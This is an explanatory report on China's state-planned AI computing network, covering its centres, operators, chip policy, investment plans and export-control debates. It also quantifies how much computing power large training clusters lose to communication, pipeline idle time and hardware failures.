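The computing network moves tasks, data and results, whereas an electricity grid delivers power. When a user orders computing time, software finds a centre with suitable free chips. The data travel there over optical fibre, and the results come back the same way.

The government plans three tiers of centres, which it calls hub, region and edge. *利好！40000亿元！投资机会来了* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster CCTV, describes large centres in areas rich in wind and solar power, medium-sized ones near the hubs, and small "token factories" close to users. The right tier for a job depends on how much delay the job can tolerate. Light takes about 5 milliseconds to travel through 1,000 kilometres of fibre. A chatbot user hardly notices such a delay, because distance mainly delays the first word of an answer. A self-driving car that needs an answer within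 a few milliseconds cannot rely on a centre on the other side of the country.

By the end of 2025, companies had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs. Delays between hubs, and between every province and the hubs, had fallen below 20 milliseconds, according to China Net, a state news portal. Guo writes that data from some regions still take 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai, which is too slow for many kinds of inference. The two figures may measure different parts of the route. Light travels 20,000 kilometres through fibre in 100 milliseconds, several times the width of China, so most of the delay Guo describes must come from equipment and indirect routes, and better networks could remove it.

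Moving large amounts of data is harder. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about five and a half hours to cross a link of 400 gigabits a second, the speed that the government wants for new backbone lines. That is acceptable for training data that is sent only once. Splitting a single training run between two distant centres is much less practical, because they would have to exchange corrections to the model after every step. For a model with 1 trillion parameters and two bytes for each correction, that means exchanging 2 terabytes, which takes 40 seconds over the same link. Developers can use several links or exchange corrections less often, and Peng Cheng Laboratory has worked with the internet company Baidu on training across separate sites. But the national network is mainly useful for distributing many independent jobs, and a developer with a very large model still needs a large cluster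 in one place.

Computing power also differs from electricity in that chips are not interchangeable. A factory can use power from any power station, but a program written for Huawei's Ascend chips does not run unchanged on another maker's chips. Guo reports that efficiency drops sharply when different makers' chips work together. The scheduling software has to match each job to the right brand of chip, so the national pool is more like several smaller ones.

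Several government bodies are building parts of the network. The National Data Administration runs a monitoring and scheduling platform. According to Xinhua, it had connected 1,370 EFLOPS by spring 2026, about 72% of the country's AI capacity. The industry ministry backs another platform, the China Computing Power Platform, whose online marketplace has more than 10,000 corporate users and offers over 2,000 products. The National Supercomputing Internet, which also links computing centres and sells their services, has its core site in Zhengzhou.

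MERICS warned that rivalry between government bodies could fragment the programme and waste money. Yicai reports that three ministries were still planning a single national platform for monitoring and scheduling as late as November 2026. Monitoring is easier than scheduling because a centre can report how many chips it has without letting anyone else decide how they are used.

### Who owns and runs the centres

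The official term "intelligent computing centre" applies regardless of who owns the building or the chips. By March 2023 more than 30 Chinese cities were building or planning such centres, and private firms such as Alibaba and SenseTime led many of the projects. Officials include these privately led centres in the national totals alongside the state's own.

Guo divides the operators into four groups, following the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute:

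| Operator | Market share | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| State telecom carriers | 28% | China Mobile, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Public cloud companies | 25% | Alibaba Cloud, Tencent Cloud |
| Computing service providers | 22% | GDS and other data-centre companies |
| Local state-owned platforms | No figure given | Companies owned by city and provincial governments |

If these groups make up the whole market, the local platforms have the remaining 25%, and they and the carriers together have slightly more than half. The state's share could be higher, since some service providers may also have state owners. Guo does not specify whether the percentages refer to revenue or computing capacity.

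The central government owns the carriers, but they sell computing power commercially at a profit. China Mobile's revenue from AI computing rose by 130% in the first half of 2026. The local platforms are in a much worse position and own much of the country's idle capacity. Guo writes that many local governments copied property developers by putting up a building, filling it with servers and waiting for tenants.

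State laboratories have helped shape the programme, although they do not appear as a separate group. The governments of Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen founded Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018 to pool resources for advanced research. The laboratory lends its machines and expertise to companies, including Huawei, which used them to develop its PanGu language models.

The NDRC plays down the state's role. Li Chao, a spokesperson for the commission, said in June 2026 that market forces would be decisive in building the network. Hou Yu of China International Engineering Consulting Corporation, a state-owned consultancy, expects companies to provide more than 70% of the investment between 2026 and 2030. That figure presumably includes the state-owned carriers, so it does not show how much investment is private.

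Recent spending suggests that the private share is large. Tencent alone invested 52.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, mainly in data centres and AI chips, up 176% from a year earlier. State-owned China Mobile spent 15.6 billion yuan on its computing network in the first half of the year, CCTV reports.

Even private operators depend on the state for land, grid connections and often credit. The state-owned Bank of China and its partners have promised the computing industry at least 300 billion yuan in financing by 2030 and plan to support at least 100 important AI centres, according to the *Economic Information Daily*. The whole system is therefore state-planned, while the carriers, local platforms and laboratories can fairly be called state-run.

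### From city centres to the "six networks"

In 2021 the NDRC began a programme to connect China's scattered computing centres. The next year the government launched "East Data, West Computing", which encourages eastern customers to use data centres further west. Planners chose eight hubs: the Beijing, Shanghai, Pearl River Delta and Chengdu–Chongqing regions, plus Inner Mongolia, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia. They also designated ten data-centre clusters, and have since added three zones to coordinate computing with electricity supply.

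The eight hubs held more than 80% of China's AI computing capacity in March 2026, but three of them are in the richest parts of the east. According to Guo's figures for June 2026, the east had 56% of capacity and the west had 33%. Market estimates put 74% of demand in the east and 11% in the west. If total demand equalled total capacity, western centres would have to find customers in other regions for about two-thirds of their capacity.

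Peng Cheng Laboratory and Huawei led China Computing Net, an early attempt to connect the centres. Its first phase went online in June 2022. They designed it to join AI centres, ordinary data centres and supercomputers, and to allocate their computing power like a utility. MERICS writes that the authorities wanted the wider national system running by 2025.

Local governments often built centres faster than they coordinated them. Liu Liehong, the first head of the National Data Administration, urged local governments in a Communist Party journal to avoid "blind and disorderly" construction.

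In April 2026 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, raised the network's political rank by making computing one of the "six networks" of national infrastructure, alongside water, electricity, telecoms, logistics and underground pipes. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* (2026) reports that China had never combined its biggest infrastructure projects in a single programme. The brokerage China Securities estimates that the programme will cost more than 26 trillion yuan in total by 2030. Governments and state policy banks will pay for most of the flood defences and similar works, while planners expect companies to pay for most of the computing.

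The NDRC and other ministries are drawing up a detailed plan for each of the six networks, Liu (2026) reports in *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*, an article for the state newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Computing centres may gain easier access to credit and closer coordination with the electricity grid. The NDRC admits that electricity planning and pricing still cause problems.

### The ban on foreign chips in state-funded centres

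In November 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese regulators had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. According to details quoted in Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency*, projects less than 30% complete had to remove any installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide on projects further along case by case.

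Trivium, a consultancy that follows Chinese policy, thinks the ban covers most of the industry, because the vast majority of Chinese data centres take at least some state money. Only a small group of private companies that pay for their own centres would be exempt. The ban can therefore apply to centres that the state neither owns nor runs.

The authorities never published the guidance, and Trivium thinks this was a deliberate choice to stay flexible. If Chinese chips turn out to be too scarce or too weak, officials can quietly let some foreign ones back in. The ban should also give Chinese chipmakers a protected market, where they can sell chips that don't match Nvidia's best.

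The ban also makes the state's other aims harder to achieve. A public utility should be cheap and easy to use, but state-funded centres are no longer allowed to buy the chips that most AI developers know best. After technology companies complained about the running costs of Chinese chips, some local governments began subsidising electricity for large data centres.

### The 2 trillion yuan draft

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years. Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, summarises the main points:

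- The NDRC would lead the work and connect the country's computing centres in a single network by 2028.
- China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the network.
- Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips.
- Government borrowing would provide part of the money.

The plan would make the network much more state-run, since the carriers now have only 28% of the market. But its 80% minimum for domestic chips looks looser than the 2025 guidance, which allowed no foreign AI chips in new state-funded projects, possibly because the 80% applies to the whole network, including older and private centres. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, questions whether Chinese factories can make enough chips for the plan.

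The Chinese government does not appear to have published this plan or confirmed the 80% rule. But a day after Bloomberg's report, the party newspaper Global Times repeated the 2 trillion yuan figure, without disputing it, in *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure* (2026).

At the end of July, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the computing network between 2026 and 2030, which he attributed to unnamed institutions. Jiang also said that companies would make most of the investment, so his figure probably covers private spending that Bloomberg's does not. Hou estimates 6 trillion yuan, but he counts the entire supply chain. Hou puts investment in computing infrastructure in 2026 at just over 400 billion yuan. At that rate the total would be only about 2 trillion yuan by 2030, so spending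 would have to rise steeply to reach Jiang's figure.

Parts of the draft resemble policies that ministries have since made public. On 7 September the industry ministry issued its plan for the communications sector to 2030. The plan calls for clusters of 10,000 and 100,000 cards or more, and "greater efforts" to adapt systems to Chinese chips, according to CCTV. In October the party's cybersecurity and informatisation commission repeated the goal of an integrated national network, and a month later the National Data Administration did the same. Press accounts of these plans mention neither an 80% quota nor a 2 trillion yuan budget. The draft may still appear as the NDRC's detailed plan for the computing network, or officials may have dropped the quota and kept the rest.

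### National capacity in 2026

By the end of June 2026 China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres, with a combined peak of 2,185 EFLOPS in FP16, equal to that of about 2.2 million H200 chips. The average centre has about as much computing power as 4,400 H200s. Some have fewer than 500 cards, while 42 clusters had reached 10,000 cards by May, according to Global Times.

| Date | AI computing capacity (FP16) |
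|---|---|
| End of June 2025 | About 790 EFLOPS, calculated from the growth rate |
| End of March 2026 | 1,882 EFLOPS |
| End of June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS |
| 2030 target | 9,800 EFLOPS |

Capacity grew by 177%, or about 1,400 EFLOPS, in the year to June 2026. To reach the industry ministry's target by the end of 2030, China has to add about 1,700 EFLOPS a year, only slightly more than it added in that year. It would reach the target even if annual growth fell to about 40%. This is fairly cautious for a government that describes computing power as the foundation of its economy.

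The United States remains far ahead, with 68.9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025 compared with China's 14.5%, according to Guo. All these figures describe what the machines could do at full speed, and Guo estimates that China uses only 36.8% of its AI computing capacity.

Builders are adding capacity quickly in the western hubs. In Qingyang, in north-western Gansu province, a company is building a centre with more than 8,800 cabinets and a planned capacity of 108 EFLOPS, equal to about 5% of the national total in June. CCTV reported at the end of October that builders in Zhongwei, Ningxia, planned to work through the winter to keep up with orders, and that 26 centres were under construction near Hohhot, Inner Mongolia. Across the country, companies and governments had more than 150 computing-centre projects worth at least 100 million yuan each in the first seven months of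 2026.

### The Zhengzhou cluster

The best-known state-backed cluster is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, and is the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet. Customers in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere send it data over fast links and receive the results.

Trials of the cluster began in early February 2026 with 30,000 AI chips from Sugon, a supercomputer maker affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences. By April it had 60,000 chips and was in full operation, according to Raj's *China boosts 'AI for Science' computing in 2 months without US chips*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Chinese state media called it the country's largest AI cluster for scientific research. Even this national project relies on a company, a Sugon subsidiary in Henan, to help run it day to day.

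On 10 July Sugon announced that it had completed a 100,000-card cluster, the Sugon 8000 (or Dawning 8000), entirely with Chinese technology. *国内首个十万卡AI超集群“曙光8000”来了* (Chen, 2026) reports that the cluster uses chips from Hygon and other Chinese firms and a high-speed network that Sugon designed. Liquid cools the hot components by boiling off them, so Sugon can fit up to a megawatt of equipment in one cabinet.

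It is not entirely clear how the two machines are related. Chen calls the 100,000-card system a "core node", the term officials use for Zhengzhou, but does not say where it is. On 31 July, three weeks after Sugon's announcement, Jiang said that 60,000 Chinese AI chips were running in Zhengzhou. At the same briefing he said that the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 cards had gone into use, according to the financial news site JRJ's *国家发改委：十五五算力网将新增直接投资4万亿* (2026). Sugon may have expanded the Zhengzhou cluster to 100,000 cards while Jiang used the April figure, or the Sugon 8000 may include machines elsewhere.

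The Sugon 8000 can calculate with 64-bit numbers as well as the much shorter formats common in AI. Scientists need the extra precision to simulate physical processes, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Language models can be trained without it, and the 64-bit circuits take up space that a pure AI chip could use for faster low-precision arithmetic. Sugon has accepted this tradeoff in order to serve researchers and AI developers with the same machine.

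Engineers have adapted more than 300 applications to the system in over 20 fields, including drug discovery, new materials, robotics, weather and large AI models. Researchers have used it to simulate how proteins fold and how trillions of water molecules or atoms move, and to model turbulence on a grid of more than 100 trillion cells. More than 70 of the applications have run on at least 10,000 cards.

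These results are good evidence that the cluster works as a shared machine for science, but weaker evidence that it can train a leading AI model, which might occupy most of its 100,000 cards with one job for weeks. The published examples show it working at a scale of 10,000 cards, a tenth of the total. Sugon is nevertheless planning a second cluster of the same size with the AI for Science Institute in Beijing.

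## Why critics call these substitutes inefficient, costly and short of chips

Tobin (2026) set out the main doubts about China's substitutes for the best AI chips in *How China Built a Chip Industry, and Why It’s Still Not Enough*, a New York Times report of 14 February 2026, and described three of these substitutes. Companies such as Huawei link many weaker chips. The government has built "intelligent computing clusters", which Tobin calls essentially state-run data centres. AI developers also rent computing time from cloud providers such as Alibaba and Amazon.

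Tobin mainly objects that Huawei's and the state's clusters need more chips than China can make. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), the country's most advanced chipmaker, has struggled to produce enough, and its chips are prone to defects and use more electricity than the best foreign ones. Chinese researchers have reported better ways to link chips, and Zhipu, a Chinese AI start-up, said it had built its latest model entirely with Huawei's chips and software. But Tobin calls the efficiency gains limited so far and writes that Chinese companies still need huge numbers of chips. Tobin describes only renting as expensive, because Zhipu and another start-up, MiniMax, spend much more on cloud services than they earn. Other critics, but not Tobin, call the clusters expensive and the state-run centres idle.

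Critics also use "inefficient" to describe the factory, the chip or the network. Chinese companies cannot buy the Dutch firm ASML's most advanced machines, which print very fine circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, so SMIC's factories have to print their finest layers in several passes on older ASML machines. Every extra pass takes time and can introduce errors. American Affairs, a US policy journal, reports that this pushes the machines beyond their intended capabilities and often leads to low and inconsistent yields, meaning that many chips on each wafer do not work. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* calls this method "highly inefficient". That criticism is about how many working chips the factory produces, and a cluster built from those chips may still run well.

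Renting computing power abroad has become harder since February. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate by the advisory firm Hutong Research that Chinese companies get about 30% of their AI computing power from data centres abroad. The American rule of November 2026 now requires a licence for much of this business. Tencent's president said the next models could take longer to develop, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that would have served ByteDance. If Chinese companies lose this foreign capacity, they will depend more on clusters at home.

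### A limit on both quality and quantity

The most far-reaching criticism comes from analysts who support export controls. McGuire, in *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis of December 2025 for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues as follows:

1. The computing power a country produces is the number of its chips multiplied by the performance of each.
2. Controls on chipmaking equipment hold SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. This limits the performance of each Chinese chip.
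3. The same controls limit how many chips SMIC can make, and other US rules stop Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's.
4. American companies are increasing both the number and the performance of their chips, while the computing power used to train a leading model grows about fourfold a year.

McGuire concludes that Huawei cannot make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The argument holds even if Huawei's networks work perfectly, because linking 384 chips adds no computing power beyond what those chips already have. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025 to seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei would then need seventeen chips to match one of Nvidia's, and more if the network reduced their performance.

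Some of the evidence is weaker than the argument. The Ascend 950 has less raw computing power than the older 910C, which McGuire suggests may be a sign that Huawei is having trouble with production. But Huawei may have accepted less computing power in return for the 950's faster links. The forecast was also based on the Ascend 960 arriving at the end of 2027. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) reports that Huawei now expects to have the 960DT ready in the first quarter. The chip may still be scarce even if it is ready early.

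Defenders reply that neither limit is fixed. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a strategy in which SMIC doubles its capacity and Huawei uses advanced packaging to combine smaller pieces of silicon. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, argues in ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026) that whole-system performance matters more than the nanometre label, and that Chinese processors already perform at 7- and 5-nanometre levels. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) see limited manufacturing as a more immediate constraint than chip design, so more capacity would help. But doubling it would not be enough to refute McGuire, whose forecast already assumes that Huawei's output doubles in 2027.

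A better reply is that China may not need to match American computing power. DW, the German broadcaster, reported in April 2026 that China was concentrating on practical AI for industry, which needs less computing power and is easy for Chinese chips to handle. The gap with Nvidia hardly matters to a factory that inspects parts with a small model, but it matters a great deal to a company training a model to compete with the best American ones. The analyst Rühlig told DW that China might need "a decade or so" to catch up.

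### Complexity, cost and weak demand

Even a company with plenty of chips might not want to put hundreds of them in one supernode. *China Bets on Chip Clusters to Survive U.S. Sanctions*, Liu's February 2026 analysis for the Chinese business publisher Caixin, says that such a machine needs much more cooling, power and communication than a small one, is harder to keep stable, and often costs tens of millions of yuan. Commercial customers want cheap, reliable answers and do not care how many chips produce them. Several industry experts told Liu that supernodes of about 64 chips can handle the vast majority of current inference, and that the benefit of adding more chips falls rapidly. If they are right, the largest supernodes will go mainly to big state-owned enterprises with special needs, and manufacturers would do better to work on reliability.

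An employee of the server maker IEIT Systems told Liu that its current servers could process a million tokens for about 1 yuan (14 US cents), but that costs would have to fall about tenfold every year for AI to become a basic utility. A larger supernode helps only if it lowers the cost per token as well as raising total speed.

The figure of 64 chips is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-R1. With 100 users per chip, each expert receives about 25 tokens at a time on 8 chips, 200 on 64 chips and 500 on 160. The machine reads the expert's parameters from memory once in each case, so going from 8 chips to 64 cuts this reading by 87.5% per token, while going from 64 to 160 saves only another 7.5% of the original amount. The figure could be different for larger models, which need more memory, and for weaker chips, since 64 of Huawei's 910Cs have only about as much peak computing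 power as 20 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 64-chip estimate is also for inference, so developers can't use it to decide how many chips to link for training.

Liu's sources are mostly unnamed employees of companies that sell chips, servers or computing power, and some of them probably compete with Huawei. Robert Atkinson, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, had less of a commercial stake and made a milder point three years earlier. In ITIF's *US tech leaders aim for fewer export curbs on AI chips* (2023), he said that combining weaker chips worked but cost more and used more energy, and that "the Chinese are happy to do that". A government may accept the extra cost for the sake of independence, but a start-up that has to match its competitors' prices may not be able to afford it.

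Defenders answer that customers are now ordering the machines. In late 2026, China Telecom invited bids for an estimated 5,248 servers and other equipment for supernode clusters, which will train large models and serve many users at once. Up to five suppliers can win contracts. Global Times' *Can China's chips power its AI boom?* (2026) presents the order as a sign of large demand that will bring Chinese chipmakers more revenue for research. The order weakens the claim that nobody needs large supernodes. But China Telecom is state-owned, so it is the kind of customer that Liu's sources expected, and its purchase is weak evidence of what private companies would choose.

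### Centres built before anyone needs them

Chinese critics of the local computing centres, such as the researcher Guo and the official Liu Liehong, are more concerned with the people who decide to build them. They argue that a local government can report new investment, construction jobs and computing capacity as soon as a centre opens. Attracting customers and helping them adapt their software to the chips takes longer and adds nothing to the investment figures. Officials who have to meet investment targets therefore have a reason to build even where few users are waiting, and capacity grows faster than use. Balavadze (2026) says in *China's AI Strategy*, a report for the consultancy Rosa & Roubini Associates, that the data-centre surge has gone from boom to glut.

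This explanation fits the official case for the national network, in which planners count investment and jobs among the benefits. But it is hard to prove for any one centre, because a centre may also be empty because the city expected customers who never came, or bought chips that nobody wanted to write software for. Each cause would need a different remedy.

Defenders point to busy centres. In Wuxi, in eastern China, a centre with 2,000 cards from the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads is running close to full capacity, according to Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. This shows that a centre with Chinese chips can find users, but one successful centre chosen by a party newspaper does not establish how well hundreds of others are doing. The government also hopes that the national network will send distant customers to centres with too few local customers.

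### How a shortage and a glut can coexist

Critics say China has both too few chips and too many computing centres. Both can be true, because idle chips are often no help to a developer who is short of them. They may be too old or too far away, or need software the developer does not have. Benjamin Ho of the bank Maybank told Kok and colleagues that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Spare capacity in a centre with older or unfamiliar chips would not necessarily shorten that wait.

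Each criticism could also stop being true while the others still held. If SMIC greatly increased its output, the shortage would ease, but supernodes might still be too expensive for private customers, and local governments might fill more empty buildings with the new chips. If Huawei halved the price of a supernode, the objection to its price would weaken, but China would have no more chips than before. If every state-run centre filled up, the complaint about wasteful building would weaken, but the shortage would look worse.

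Liu's "insufficient demand" refers only to very large supernodes. A customer who rejects one may still want thousands of chips in smaller groups.

### What clustering means for export controls

A limit on each chip's performance works less well if buyers can link many weaker chips with little loss, and better if the number of chips is also limited. McGuire's argument therefore applies mainly to chips made in China, where equipment controls restrict supply. It applies much less to the weaker cards that Nvidia may still sell there, which Chinese companies have ordered by the million. For imported chips, Washington would have to restrict their number as well as their speed, as it tried to do when it limited H200 shipments.

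McGuire sees Huawei's difficulties as "evidence that the controls are working" and opposes sales of the H200. According to McGuire's analysis, selling China 3 million of them in one year would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Many members of Congress want tighter rules. Tang reports that bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have the Commerce Department track chips after sale, and press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

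Opponents of the controls argue that they have given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Xiang Ligang, who has advised the Chinese government on technology, said in The Star's *China remakes its chip business* (2023) that sanctions had created "space in the market" for domestic firms. That space could be large, since Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Hutong Research. Software makes the protection more valuable. In *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. Developers who can't get them can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost, which brings Huawei revenue and feedback.

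Both arguments can be true, because they cover different periods. Tobin writes that the controls slowed China's chip development but "added fuel" to its drive for self-sufficiency. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports keeping the controls but similarly concludes that they can slow and disrupt Chinese efforts, not stop them. It adds that they remain useful if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei and SMIC from offering a viable alternative to Nvidia and TSMC. It also notes that Ren Zhengfei told President Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028.

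The case against the controls has a weakness, however, because Beijing protects Huawei's market too. It bars foreign chips from state-funded centres and has let few H200s into the country. McGuire thought in 2025 that China was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. But Beijing kept restricting imports after Washington approved the H200, which suggests it also wants to protect its own chipmakers. Supporters of American sales hope they will take customers from Huawei, and opponents fear they will give China more computing power, but import limits would reduce both effects.

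Chinese chipmakers also cannot produce more chips straight away, even in a protected market. SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity in November 2026, so new orders mostly have to wait until it builds more factories. It needs equipment for those factories. Washington could sell China finished chips that compete with Huawei's while withholding the machines SMIC needs to catch up, which is roughly what the H200 policy did. But limits on equipment help Chinese toolmakers, just as limits on chips help Huawei. NPR's *In the shadow of U.S. export controls* describes SiCarrier, founded only four years earlier, as a key member of a state-backed "national team" that is trying to overcome the restrictions.

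### Five disputed facts

Critics and defenders give different answers to five questions:

- How much computing power do clusters lose when their chips wait for one another, for data or for repairs?
- How much more electricity and money do many weaker chips need to do the same work as a few strong ones?
- How many AI chips can Chinese factories make, and can they get enough high-bandwidth memory for them?
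- Have Chinese clusters trained leading models from start to finish and served them to large numbers of users?
- How much of the computing power in the state-run centres do customers actually use?

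## How much computing power is lost when chips are networked

In most published training runs, AI clusters turn less than half of their peak arithmetic into useful work, whichever company made the chips. Reported figures for this share, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), range from 19 to 52% for large runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, which overlaps with the range on Nvidia's. Networking explains only part of the loss. But each kind of loss tends to grow with cluster size, and the largest Ascend run discussed here used 8,192 chips.

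Xu Qingwei of the computing firm Lanxin said in July 2026 that effective utilisation and value for money had replaced theoretical peak power as the industry's main measures (Lü, 2026, *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”*).

### Waiting for data

The loss here comes from exposed communication, the waiting time that software cannot hide behind other calculations.

Chips spend a larger share of each step waiting as a cluster grows, because developers can't keep enlarging the batch of text that the cluster processes in each step. Beyond a certain size, a bigger batch makes training less effective. Suppose 1,000 chips compute a step in 10 seconds and then take 1 second to exchange corrections. If 10,000 chips share the same batch, they compute the step in 1 second, but the exchange still takes about 1 second because each chip has about as much data to exchange as before. Waiting rises from 9% of the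 step to about 50%.

More computing power is lost when chips are farther apart. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that the American company Meta spread over several buildings. Compared with messages within a rack, messages take 7 times as long between racks in the same zone of a building, 15 times as long between zones, and 30 times as long between buildings. The links between zones have about a third of the capacity needed for all the chips to send data at full speed.

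The loss can be modest if the network is good and the batch grows with the cluster. *AXLearn* (2025), a paper on Apple's training software, reports tests on Google's TPU chips in which each chip's share of the batch stayed the same. MFU fell from 63.0% on 256 chips to 52.4% on 4,096, so 16 times as many chips did about 13 times as much work. For another model, MFU fell from 40.6% on 8,192 chips to 37.6% on 32,768.

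Networked chips lose much more computing power on small models, because they have too little arithmetic to do while data move between them. *TurboGR* (2026) covers recommendation models on the Ascend 910B, the predecessor of the 910C. As the researchers added chips, models with 84 million and 202 million parameters kept 93% and 94% of the ideal speed-up, while a model with 170,000 parameters kept 38%.

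Mixture-of-experts models put more load on the network, even inside a supernode. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 505-billion-parameter model on 384 Ascend 910C chips, the number in a full CloudMatrix384. The chips spent 65.1% of each step computing, 31.4% waiting for data and 3.5% idle for other reasons. Sending tokens to their experts and back accounted for 19.5% of the step.

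But the MFU of this run was only 19.1%. Even while computing, the chips did useful arithmetic at just 29% of their peak speed. One reason is that they calculated many intermediate results twice to save memory, and MFU doesn't count the repetition. Reading memory and multiplying small matrices also keep a chip below its peak. If the data exchange had taken no time, MFU would have risen only to about 28%, recovering about a ninth of the missing computing power.

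### Uneven work and idle pipelines

Since each training step usually has to wait for the slowest chip, delays become more frequent as clusters grow. If each chip has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being slow in a given step, a slow chip delays about 10% of steps with 100 chips, 63% with 1,000 and nearly all with 10,000.

In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts receive more tokens than others, and the chips that hold them fall behind. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), a paper by Huawei's Pangu team about a 718-billion-parameter model, describes two remedies. Developers can limit how many tokens each expert accepts and let the rest skip it. When the team tested this, about 8% of tokens missed an expert in the large model, and a smaller model learned less well. The team instead predicted which experts would be busy and moved them between chips during training. This removed 80 to 90% of the imbalance and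 raised MFU by a tenth.

The ordinary processors that send instructions to the AI chips also cause random delays. These delays happen at different moments on each server, and any one of them can hold up the whole cluster. Reducing them was among the team's most effective changes.

Idle time also arises between pipeline stages, the groups of chips that hold successive layers of a model. The software cuts the batch into small pieces and passes them from stage to stage. The last stage has nothing to do until the first piece arrives, and the first stage has nothing to do while the last pieces finish. With *p* stages and *n* pieces, the idle share is:

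idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team, gives the example of a 135-billion-parameter model on 8,192 Ascend chips. The cluster held 128 copies of the model, each split into 8 stages of 8 chips. Each copy processed 16 of the 2,048 text sequences in a batch. If each piece is one sequence, the idle share is 7 ÷ (7 + 16), or 30%, which matches the team's figure.

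Doubling the number of chips to 16,384 would make room for 256 copies of the model. With the same batch, each copy would get only 8 sequences, and the idle share would rise to 47%. The team reduced this loss by giving each chip six small groups of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large group. This made each wait about a sixth as long and cut the idle share to 6.8% on 8,192 chips; on 16,384 it would be about 13%. For Pangu Ultra MoE, which had 16 stages, a similar method cut idle time from 19.0% to 10.5%.

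### Failures and restarts

When one chip fails, most training software stops the whole job. The cluster replaces the faulty server, reloads the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeats the work done since then. If every chip fails at the same average rate, the average time between interruptions is one chip's average time between failures divided by the number of chips. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements that support this rule for jobs with more than 32 chips.

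*FFTrainer* (2025) puts the average time between failures at 80,000 to 100,000 hours for most commodity AI chips. Cables, memory, power supplies and software fail too. The AI company Reflection trained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia B300 chips, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 103 recoveries in about 20 days of training, or one for every 29,000 chip-hours. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 chips, or one for every 30,000 chip-hours.

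| Chips | Time between interruptions, chip failures only (100,000 hours per chip) | Time between interruptions, all causes (30,000 hours per chip) | Time lost if each restart takes 10 minutes, all causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 30 hours | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 10 hours | 3 hours | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1 hour | 18 minutes | 56% |

The last row matches Meta's experience. Its engineers needed up to 10 minutes to restart a job on 100,000 chips, which left only 44% of the time for training. The rule may be too optimistic for the largest clusters. In a job on about 32,000 chips, Meta had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one per 83,000 chip-hours at eight chips per server. Failures at 100,000 chips were nearly three times as frequent as they would have been at that rate.

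Restarts also take longer on bigger clusters. Setting up connections between all the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 chips and about 200 seconds with 98,000. Some faults corrupt results without stopping the job. Meta traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, and some investigations took days.

Frequent failures make it necessary to save checkpoints more often, which takes time as well. *SPARe* gives a formula for the interval that keeps a cluster available for the most time:

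best interval = S + √(S² + 2S × (F + R))

S is the time to save a checkpoint, F the time between failures and R the time to restart. If saving takes 1 minute and restarting takes 10, a cluster that fails every 10 hours should save about every 36 minutes, and saving takes up about 3% of its time. A cluster that fails every 18 minutes should save about every 9 minutes, and saving takes up more than a tenth of its time.

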